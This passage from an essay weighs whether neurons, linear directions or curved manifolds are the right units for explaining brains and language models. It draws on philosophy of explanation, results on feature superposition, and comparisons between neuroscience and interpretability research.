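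Nobody knows whether the cortex has such wiring, and Langdon and colleagues present it as one candidate among many. Even where a circuit exists, it may be hard to detect by examining one cell at a time. In simulated networks trained to track position, the connections of any one unit look random, but averaging over many units reveals local excitation and widespread inhibition, as in the hand-built models. Finding the circuit can therefore require pooling across many units, as finding the manifold does.

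### Whether a model's parts must match the brain's

The demand for a circuit resembles a principle that the philosophers Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, they argue that a model explains a phenomenon, rather than merely redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism.

One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their index fingers so that one bends while the other straightens tend to slip into bending both together as they speed up. The model describes the phase difference φ between the fingers:

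dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The alternating movement (φ = 180 degrees) is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The equation therefore predicts the switch, but a and b do not correspond to any identified part of the nervous system, so by Kaplan and Craver's principle the model describes the switch without explaining it.

A position on a manifold is a harder case because it corresponds to a combination of many neurons. If any combination a researcher can calculate counts as an element of the mechanism, every manifold passes. A more useful version of the principle would accept only combinations that some other part of the system responds to. The sum n · r passes that test because it sets the population's input to itself, but a principal axis might not.

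Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that some explanations work by leaving the parts out. Neurons with quite different ion channels can share a pattern in which firing starts at a very low rate when the input current passes a threshold, then rises smoothly. Close to the threshold, detailed models of all these neurons reduce to the same equation, in which the firing rate is proportional to

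√I

where I is the current above threshold. Quadrupling I doubles the rate, whichever channels the cell has. A full list of one cell's channels could explain why that cell fires, but not why cells with different channels behave alike.

A mechanist can correctly answer that each cell's channels still have to produce the right kind of threshold, but this explains only one cell at a time. For manifolds, too, the best explanation depends on the question. A researcher needs the fly's wiring to explain how it keeps track of its heading, but needs to know what fly and mouse circuits have in common to explain why both animals represent heading on a ring despite differences in wiring.

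Philosophers disagree about how far this reply holds. Barack (2021) holds that dynamical models describe dynamical systems that are distinct from mechanisms. But Brun, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, argues that many, though not all, accounts of computational explanation can meet the same criteria as causal explanation.

### Patterns that shorten a description

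Gallego's comparison with chairs has a more precise counterpart in Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them point by point, even if that description contains some errors.

A recording of 1,000 neurons at 1,000 moments contains a million numbers. If all the neurons have bell-shaped tuning, 9 degrees wide, to one angle, then by De and Chaudhuri's formula, capturing 95 per cent of the variance takes about 18 straight axes. Each axis requires 1,000 numbers for the neurons and 1,000 for the moments, so the 18 axes require 36,000. One could instead give the height, width and preferred angle of each neuron's tuning curve, plus the angle at each moment. That requires only 4,000 numbers, and what it misses is mostly noise.

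By Dennett's standard, the curve is a better description than the 18 axes. But 3,000 of the 4,000 numbers describe tuning curves, so the shorter description uses both the neurons and the manifold. After a rotation of the population's states, three numbers would no longer be enough to describe each neuron's curve, so the saving depends partly on the neurons' own axes.

However, this standard is easy to meet. The circle of months in a word embedding meets it, although nothing in the embedding uses the circle. Dennett also accepted that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Showing that a manifold is real in this sense therefore does not rule out other units or show that the manifold does anything.

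### If neurons do all the causing

A real pattern might still have no effects of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument makes this case about mental causes, and it applies equally well to manifolds. Its premises would then be that (1) individual neurons and their connections are enough to produce every later spike and movement; (2) a position on a manifold is distinct from the activity of those neurons; and (3) effects do not generally have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own. It follows that position on a manifold causes nothing.

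If this argument worked, it would count against neurons as well. A neuron's molecules are enough to produce its spikes, so the neuron would have nothing left to cause, and the same reasoning would then rule out the molecules in favor of their atoms. Anyone who uses the argument against manifolds but not against neurons needs a reason to stop at neurons. Gallego makes a related point, suggesting that people who had seen atoms before they saw furniture might have said that chairs are not real.

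The premise that position is something other than neural activity is also doubtful. At any one moment, the population's position is just its firing rates described another way, so the two cannot be competing causes. But many patterns of firing can share one position, so a researcher stating a general causal rule still has to choose a description.

Interventionists such as James Woodward treat a cause as something that would change the effect if an experimenter changed it. They prefer the description that includes everything that makes a difference to the effect and nothing else. Suppose that a downstream cell fires whenever the rates of neurons A and B add up to more than 10. The cell fires when A is 7 and B is 5, but it would also have fired if both had been 6, so the exact pair of rates is too detailed. Lowering the sum to 8 in any way stops the cell from firing, so the cause is that the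 sum was above 10. If the cell had received input from A alone, the cause would have been A's rate, not the sum. The right level therefore depends on the wiring and can differ between downstream cells.

For an interventionist, the sum can be a cause even though nobody can change it without changing neuron A or B, as long as every way of making the same change to the sum has the same effect. Some combined quantities fail this test. Raising a person's total cholesterol, for example, has different implications for heart disease depending on which kind of cholesterol increases, so total cholesterol is not a well-defined cause.

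A more precise version of the hypothalamus experiment would apply this test by stimulating different groups of cells to move activity to the same point on the line attractor. If the activity then behaved the same way each time, position on the line would be the right description of the cause. If it behaved differently, the identity of the cells would matter too.

Feucht and colleagues came close to running this test when they swapped activity between plain sums and calendar questions in Llama. The swaps worked across very different prompts but still distinguished sums that lead to the same month. The sum is therefore about the right level of description for this step, while the month is too coarse and the whole prompt is too detailed. The success is somewhat less surprising because their method searched for a subspace that had such effects.

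Interventions can also mislead researchers about what a part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing it immediately disrupts singing, but birds recover their song after experimenters permanently destroy the region. Sudden silencing seems to disturb other circuits that can eventually function without the region. In language models, an intervention can instead make a part look less important than it was, because later parts of the model partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head. Hu and colleagues therefore separate evidence that a component matters from evidence about its role. The latter requires predicting what should change, where, and what should stay the same.

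### Different dictionaries for the same activations

A realist about linear features faces a further problem, because one set of activations can have many decompositions. In a plane, let d₀, d₆₀ and d₁₂₀ be directions of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Then

d₀ + d₁₂₀ = d₆₀

so the same activation could be one feature with intensity 1 or two features with intensity 1 each. An SAE's preference for few active directions favours the single feature. But this settles the matter only for a fixed dictionary, and the SAE has to learn its dictionary as well.

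Dictionary learning may not produce a unique answer when activity lies on a circle. One SAE might place twelve directions at 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on, while another places them at 15, 45, 75 degrees and so on. If activity is spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries reconstruct it equally well and equally sparsely, yet they have no direction in common. The points where one feature takes over from the next are therefore properties of the dictionary, not of the network.

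Evidence from trained SAEs fits this example. Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite 2026 work in which individual features varied between independently trained SAEs, while the subspaces the features occupied were reproducible. That result favours subspaces over single directions as the stable unit, but it does not show that activity within those subspaces is curved. Some individual features may also be stable, as those for the character count seem to be.

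Manifold methods have the same problem because, as Langdon and colleagues point out, researchers can project the same activity onto a few dimensions in infinitely many ways. One test used simulated networks that had to use one property of a stimulus and ignore another. A regression method and a method that inferred a small hidden circuit gave contradictory accounts of the second property. Only the circuit method's account held up when researchers perturbed the networks.

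The nonlinear function in an MLP determines which units are its neurons, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. But retraining the network from a different starting point generally gives different neurons. Hu and colleagues note that circuit-level algorithms can stay fairly consistent across training and model size even when the components that implement them change.

### What realism about each unit requires

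Even when a feature can be described in more than one way, some facts about it can be the same under every description, just as the distance from Lisbon to Paris is the same wherever longitude is measured from. A realist should therefore look for what different methods of analysis agree on, then check whether other parts of the network respond to it. Agreement alone is weak evidence if the methods share a bias, as SAEs do when their training rewards the same kind of sparsity.

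| Unit | What a realist needs to show | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network treats each neuron separately, and one description of its role also holds for unfamiliar inputs | MLPs treat neurons separately; descriptions work well for strong activations, mostly on ordinary text |
| Direction | Independent methods find the same direction, and later layers respond to intensity along it in the same way whatever else is active | Steering along many directions works, but separately trained SAEs can disagree about individual features |
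| Manifold | Later layers respond to position on the curve in a way that the surrounding flat subspace does not explain | Attention heads compare positions on two curves when a model breaks lines; few experiments test points off a curve but inside its subspace |

These conditions can hold together. A neuron might consistently detect one stretch of a curve while a later layer responds to position on the whole curve. A network could also meet the condition for directions in one layer and the condition for manifolds in another.

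### Pluralists and instrumentalists

Pluralists accept several descriptions and choose between them according to the question they are asking. Perich takes roughly this position about the brain, as do Gurnee and colleagues about line breaks, where they accept both the list of features and the curve as descriptions.

Instrumentalists ask only whether a description is useful. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* contrasts the view that manifolds are purely descriptive, which is close to Humphries's weak principle, with the view that they reveal more fundamental dynamics.

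Whether a manifold is real or only a summary of ordinary activity matters most when conditions change. If it is a summary, there is no reason to expect it to stay accurate after an experimenter forces the population into an unusual state. The line attractor description of hypothalamic activity did stay accurate when experimenters pushed activity off the line. An instrumentalist can count that result as a successful prediction, but must explain why the summary kept working without saying that the manifold is real.

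Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, offers a form of realism that does not depend on defining representation. An engineer who says that part of a circuit represents a logical AND is using logic as a model of how the circuit's parts affect one another. Although the engineer chooses the label, whether the parts behave as the model predicts is a matter of fact. Similarly, someone who calls a ring of states "the months" is using the calendar as a model of the network. The calendar was the wrong model for the layer where Llama adds 6 and 8, and ordinary arithmetic was a better one.

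Pluralism works as long as the descriptions make the same predictions, but their predictions can differ for states that the network does not normally reach. Suppose a researcher activates the feature for about 40 characters and the feature for about 100 characters together, each at half strength. If later layers respond to each feature separately, the model should behave as though both counts were partly present. If they respond instead to position on the curve, the mixed state corresponds to no count, and the list of features would predict the model's behaviour badly.

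## Where brains and artificial networks differ

Many arguments about the brain's units depend on properties of brains, such as noisy cells or connections that loop back. Language models have only some of these properties, so how far each argument applies to features depends on which properties it relies on.

### Few shared variables, many stored features

Studies of neural manifolds usually find that the activity of many neurons reflects a few shared variables. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that this makes the signals of different neurons highly redundant. Superposition is the reverse, because the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

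A network's activity can have fewer dimensions than the network has features if only a few features are active at a time. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is active at any moment. The network's states then lie on three rays from the origin. The intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number gives a state's position on its ray, but describing all three rays together takes two axes.

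An experiment with a narrow range of inputs would miss most of the features. If a network stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions but the inputs vary only three features, the recorded activity will stay within three dimensions. A low-dimensional recording is therefore not evidence against superposition.

Recent theorems show how sparse feature activity has to be. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that a layer's activity is a weighted sum of feature directions and the claim that a weighted sum of that activity can recover each feature. They asked how wide a layer must be if there are m features and at most k are active at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxed the requirement on the readout, allowing it to fail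 on a small share of feature combinations.

| How a reader recovers the features | Combinations it must get right | Sufficient width, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| A nonlinear search for the sparsest explanation | All | k log(m/k) |
| Weighted sums | Nearly all | k log m |
| Weighted sums | All | k² log m |

The k² comes from overlap between directions. Random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so if k active features all push a reading the same way, the error is about k/√d. Keeping that error below a fixed tolerance requires d to grow with k². Usually, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the error is only about √k/√d and d needs to grow only with k. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions does much better than k² if every combination of active features has to work.

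For example, suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, and a readout must distinguish features with intensity 1 from inactive ones. By Vompa's formula, about 26 features can be active at once with at most a 1 per cent risk of any error. If every combination had to be read correctly, only about four could be active. The features "December" and "Christmas" make each other easier to detect, but Vompa points out that unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July" lack this benefit.

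The number of features that fit in a layer rises exponentially with its width, but the rate depends on what the layer must do with them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses units that detect when several features are active together. Setting their threshold at the midpoint instead of at a better value reduces the number of features the layer can handle from m to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

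In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that a network able to compute any of a family of logical tasks needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the known constructions for such computation handle between about d^1.5 and d² features, where d is the network's width. For a width of 4,096, that is roughly 260,000 to 17 million features, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

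These results weaken a common Hopfieldian argument, that a population's path looks much the same whichever neurons one records. The argument depends on redundancy. In the example with a million features, a researcher who recorded 400 of the 4,096 coordinates could reliably separate only about two active features instead of 26. The argument could still hold for a language model on a narrow task, where few features vary.

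The theorems also take the list of features as given. An SAE can split a single curve into many directions, so it can have far more features than there are variables in the network. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) acknowledges that some features have more complicated geometry than a single direction, although sparse coding can still find their local structure.

### What counts as a single unit

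Evidence that the axes of individual neurons matter in cortex is relevant to MLP neurons but not to the coordinates of the residual stream. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, just as each cortical neuron has its own firing threshold. For the residual stream, the arguments from rotation apply instead.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated each of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream as a "unit" and tracked its value through 64 stages, one before each attention block and each MLP block. Most units' values correlated strongly from one stage to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They found this surprising because the residual stream has no privileged axes.

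It is less surprising given that each block only adds to the stream. If the addition is unrelated to what is already there and varies 75 per cent as much, the correlation between the values before and after is

1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8

and this holds along any direction, not just along the coordinates. Repeating the measurement on randomly rotated axes would show whether the coordinates are special.

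Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can look polysemantic without superposition if two perpendicular features are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex is therefore not evidence that brains use superposition, nor is a residual-stream coordinate with several meanings evidence that an artificial network does.

### Recurrent circuits and layers applied once

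The leading explanation for the head-direction ring during sleep and for the line attractor in the hypothalamus is recurrence, in which a population's output repeatedly returns to it through the same connections. An ordinary transformer applies each layer only once per token. It does loop over tokens when generating text, since each generated token is added to the input, but every new token goes through the same fixed series of layers.

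When disturbed activity recovers, local connections aren't always the cause, even in a brain. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a motor-planning area that mice have in both hemispheres. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its planning activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement, so the intact side had apparently restored the other after the one-sided silencing.

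Some researchers apply dynamical methods to transformers by treating layers as moments in time. The state h after one block is

h_new = h + f(h)

where f(h) is what the block adds, and this resembles one step of a system that changes over time. Fernando and Guitchounts moved Llama's activity to various points in a plane and followed it through later layers. They report self-correcting paths, with attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers.

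The network resembles an attractor only to a limited extent, because each block applies its own function f. If disturbed paths come together again, they converge on a route through the layers rather than on a state that the network can hold the way the hypothalamus can. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) also treats the layers as a path, but finds that the motion does not determine what the model is computing.

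Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across layers. The units averaged 10.7 rotations, compared with about zero when the layers were shuffled. But almost any quantity that goes up and down will circle in such a plot, because it moves right while its rate is positive and left while its rate is negative. Shuffling the layers removes this link between value and rate, so a fairer control would be random signals as smooth as the real ones, as in the dispute over motor cortex.

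Looped language models, which apply the same block of layers many times before they produce a token, are closer to recurrent circuits. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three of four such models settled quickly, and further passes hardly changed their states. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn, one of the models that settle, need different numbers of passes, and that this number is only weakly related to a token's position in the text.

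Whether attractors are possible therefore depends on the architecture, not on whether the network is biological. But these looped models receive the prompt again on every pass, so the prompt may be what holds the state at a fixed point, whereas the head-direction ring persists without a changing stimulus. A closer test would be to remove the prompt after a looped model has settled and see whether the state stays the same.

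### Complete access to the network

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists reasons why these networks are easier to study than brains. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without recording noise, return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged, and read all the connection strengths. Different laboratories can study the identical network. Convolutional image classifiers also reuse weights across the whole image, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. The essay counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

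Recordings of brain activity are improving but remain partial. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience could help make AI safer, notes that recordings of nearly every neuron existed only for the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish.

Complete access to an artificial network's units removes one reason to use population methods, which is to infer the properties of a whole population from a small sample of neurons. Claims about manifolds should also meet a higher standard in artificial networks because they are easier to test. To test states that lie off a curve but inside the flat subspace containing it, a neuroscientist would need precise control over many cells at once, whereas an interpretability researcher mainly needs computing time.

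But being able to inspect every part of a network does not guarantee understanding it. Researchers could inspect all of InceptionV1 for years before Cammarata decided that its most famous polysemantic neuron detects V shapes. Gao and Ganguli made this point in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015). They asked what neuroscientists would do if they could measure everything, and observed that artificial networks already allowed this, yet nobody had a meaningful understanding of how those networks worked.

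### Simple tasks limit the dimensions one can see

Gao and Ganguli also proposed that so many recordings have low dimension because an experiment can reveal only as much variety as its task produces. They call their measure of this variety neuronal task complexity. To calculate it, they divide the range of each task variable by the distance over which the population's activity stays similar, then multiply the results.

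Take a reaching task in which a movement can go in any direction and lasts 600 milliseconds. Suppose that activity stays similar across about 90 degrees of direction and about 100 milliseconds of time. Leaving out a constant factor, the complexity is

(360/90) × (600/100) = 24

Gao and Ganguli proved that the linear dimension of the averaged activity can't exceed the task complexity, however many neurons one records. Recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions supported the idea that the dimension is low because the tasks are simple. Narrower tuning raises the limit, because activity then changes over shorter distances.

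Their theory is also encouraging because the number of neurons needed to recover the shape of a manifold of a given intrinsic dimension grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. Raising the complexity from 24 to 576 would only double the number needed. However, this result assumes that the manifold is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes, which may not be true where cell types or individual neurons have special roles.

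*How the brain might work* (2017) suggests that low-dimensional signals may be an artefact of overly simple tasks. It adds that many standard tasks need only linear operations on sensory input, and that if natural tasks were like that, an animal could connect its sensors directly to its muscles. Consistent with this, *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) finds that ongoing activity between stimuli has a higher dimension than activity in response to a taste. Some of the extra dimensions may serve no function, but they show that the response to a stimulus doesn't use the circuit's full range of activity.

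Because of this limit, a low-dimensional recording is weaker evidence that the brain itself is low-dimensional. The limit matters less for the evidence from the head-direction ring and the grid-cell torus, which persist without a task. It also helps explain why describing activity in mouse visual cortex took hundreds of axes when the mice saw thousands of natural images.

Language models can process almost unlimited kinds of text, but interpretability researchers often test them on simple templates, and the same limit applies to those tests. Averaging a model's activity for each day of the week gives seven points, which can span at most six dimensions around their mean. The finding that a few axes hold the weekdays is therefore partly a result of testing only seven days. The finding about character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger, because the 150 averages could have spanned 149 dimensions,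 but six captured 95 per cent of the variance. Even there, averaging removed the effects of other differences between the passages.

If features are in superposition, the linear dimension should be much higher on varied text, perhaps close to the full width of the residual stream. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven clusters together, a structure that templates would hide.

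### Spikes, energy and wiring

Noise is one reason for brains to spread a variable across many neurons. A cell that fires 50 times per second produces only half a spike on average in 10 milliseconds, so a downstream cell that relied on it alone would often receive nothing in that time. A hundred such cells produce about 50 spikes, and if their firing varies independently and by a typical amount, the total usually falls within about seven of 50. Averaging removes less of the noise when neurons share fluctuations.

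The argument that populations must be the unit because single neurons are unreliable does not carry over to language models, whose activations don't have this problem. But when many features share a space, the other active features can disturb the reading of each one in a similar way. Vompa treats this interference like noise and adds its variance to that of any real noise. Spreading a feature across many dimensions can therefore still help, but the reason is interference rather than unreliable neurons.

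Another difference is that spikes take a lot of energy, so brains benefit from keeping most neurons quiet. Barlow's second dogma includes a preference for few active neurons. In an ordinary MLP, a neuron with an activation of zero takes about as much computation as any other, so saving energy can't explain why a language model can do without most of its activations on a given token. Training may favour sparse activity because it reduces interference, but sparsity by itself is not evidence that artificial neurons are units for the same reason as biological ones.

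Brains must also keep their wiring short. A cortical neuron receives input from a small fraction of the cortex, so it matters which cells carry a variable. Mineault and colleagues add that similarly tuned neurons often lie close together, which might make brains easier to interpret. In a transformer, each block can read every coordinate of the residual stream for the current token. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that distances between states determine what a reader can recover, assuming the reader has access to the whole population. The geometric argument is therefore stronger for the residual stream than for most of the brain.

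Most neurons in the cortex are either excitatory or inhibitory, while an artificial neuron can have both positive and negative output weights. Two neurons in the same MLP can swap places, along with their weights, without changing the network's output, but swapping an excitatory cell with an inhibitory one would change how the circuit works. Findings about cell types, such as the separate rings of deep and superficial hippocampal cells, therefore have no direct equivalent in an MLP. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are a possible counterpart, because the router sends different tokens to different groups of neurons.

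Mineault and colleagues estimate that the largest transformers have at least a hundred times fewer computing elements and weights than the human brain, though these models train on far more text than anyone could read. They suggest that artificial networks therefore have denser and more tangled representations. That may be true of the residual stream, but the neuron studies of late 2026 are evidence against it for MLP neurons.

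### Who compares the two fields

Researchers have often noticed that interpretability is following a path neuroscience took earlier. Chung and Abbott proposed in 2021 that the geometry of neural populations could help explain both brains and artificial networks. *Towards a unified interpretability* describes the "convergent evolution" of the two fields, from single neurons to abstract features and then to functional representations.

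Mineault and colleagues describe the same shift and infer that methods should transfer between the two fields in both directions. They compare tuning curves to tests of artificial neurons, and electrical stimulation to steering. They also mention a middle position, axis-aligned coding, in which the tuning of single neurons is not accidental but the population is still central. They see less of a parallel in dynamics, because transformers are not naturally described as a state that changes over time.

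Goodfire cites neuroscientists' work on geometry in its case for manifolds, and compares geometric structures in a network to the data structures of a computer program. Fernando and Guitchounts draw on neuroscience more critically, likening the search for circuits in language models to neuroscientists' early search for "grandmother cells", single neurons that would each stand for one specific person or thing. They propose a "neuroscience of AI" based on dynamics.

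Others draw lessons that favour no particular unit. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network need analysis at the levels of behaviour, algorithm and physical implementation. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers in both fields found units that were easy to interpret and were tempted to treat them as the mechanism. They argue that the choice of unit should instead be a hypothesis to test. They note that researchers could still decode task variables from prefrontal cortex after leaving out the individually selective neurons, but also that changing some interpretable neurons in artificial networks affects behaviour.

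Researchers can also reason from models to brains. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, start from the success of language models at handling context, where rule-based systems failed. Gao and Ganguli, however, did not believe that understanding artificial networks would directly reveal how the brain's far more complex networks operate, though they thought that trying would help neuroscientists decide what understanding requires.

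The shared history is weak evidence that manifolds are the right unit for language models. Interpretability researchers borrowed concepts and methods from neuroscience, including sparse coding and PCA, so the two fields are not independent. Both fields also started with the units that were easiest to examine. And some interpretability researchers who had moved on to directions and manifolds returned to single neurons in 2026.
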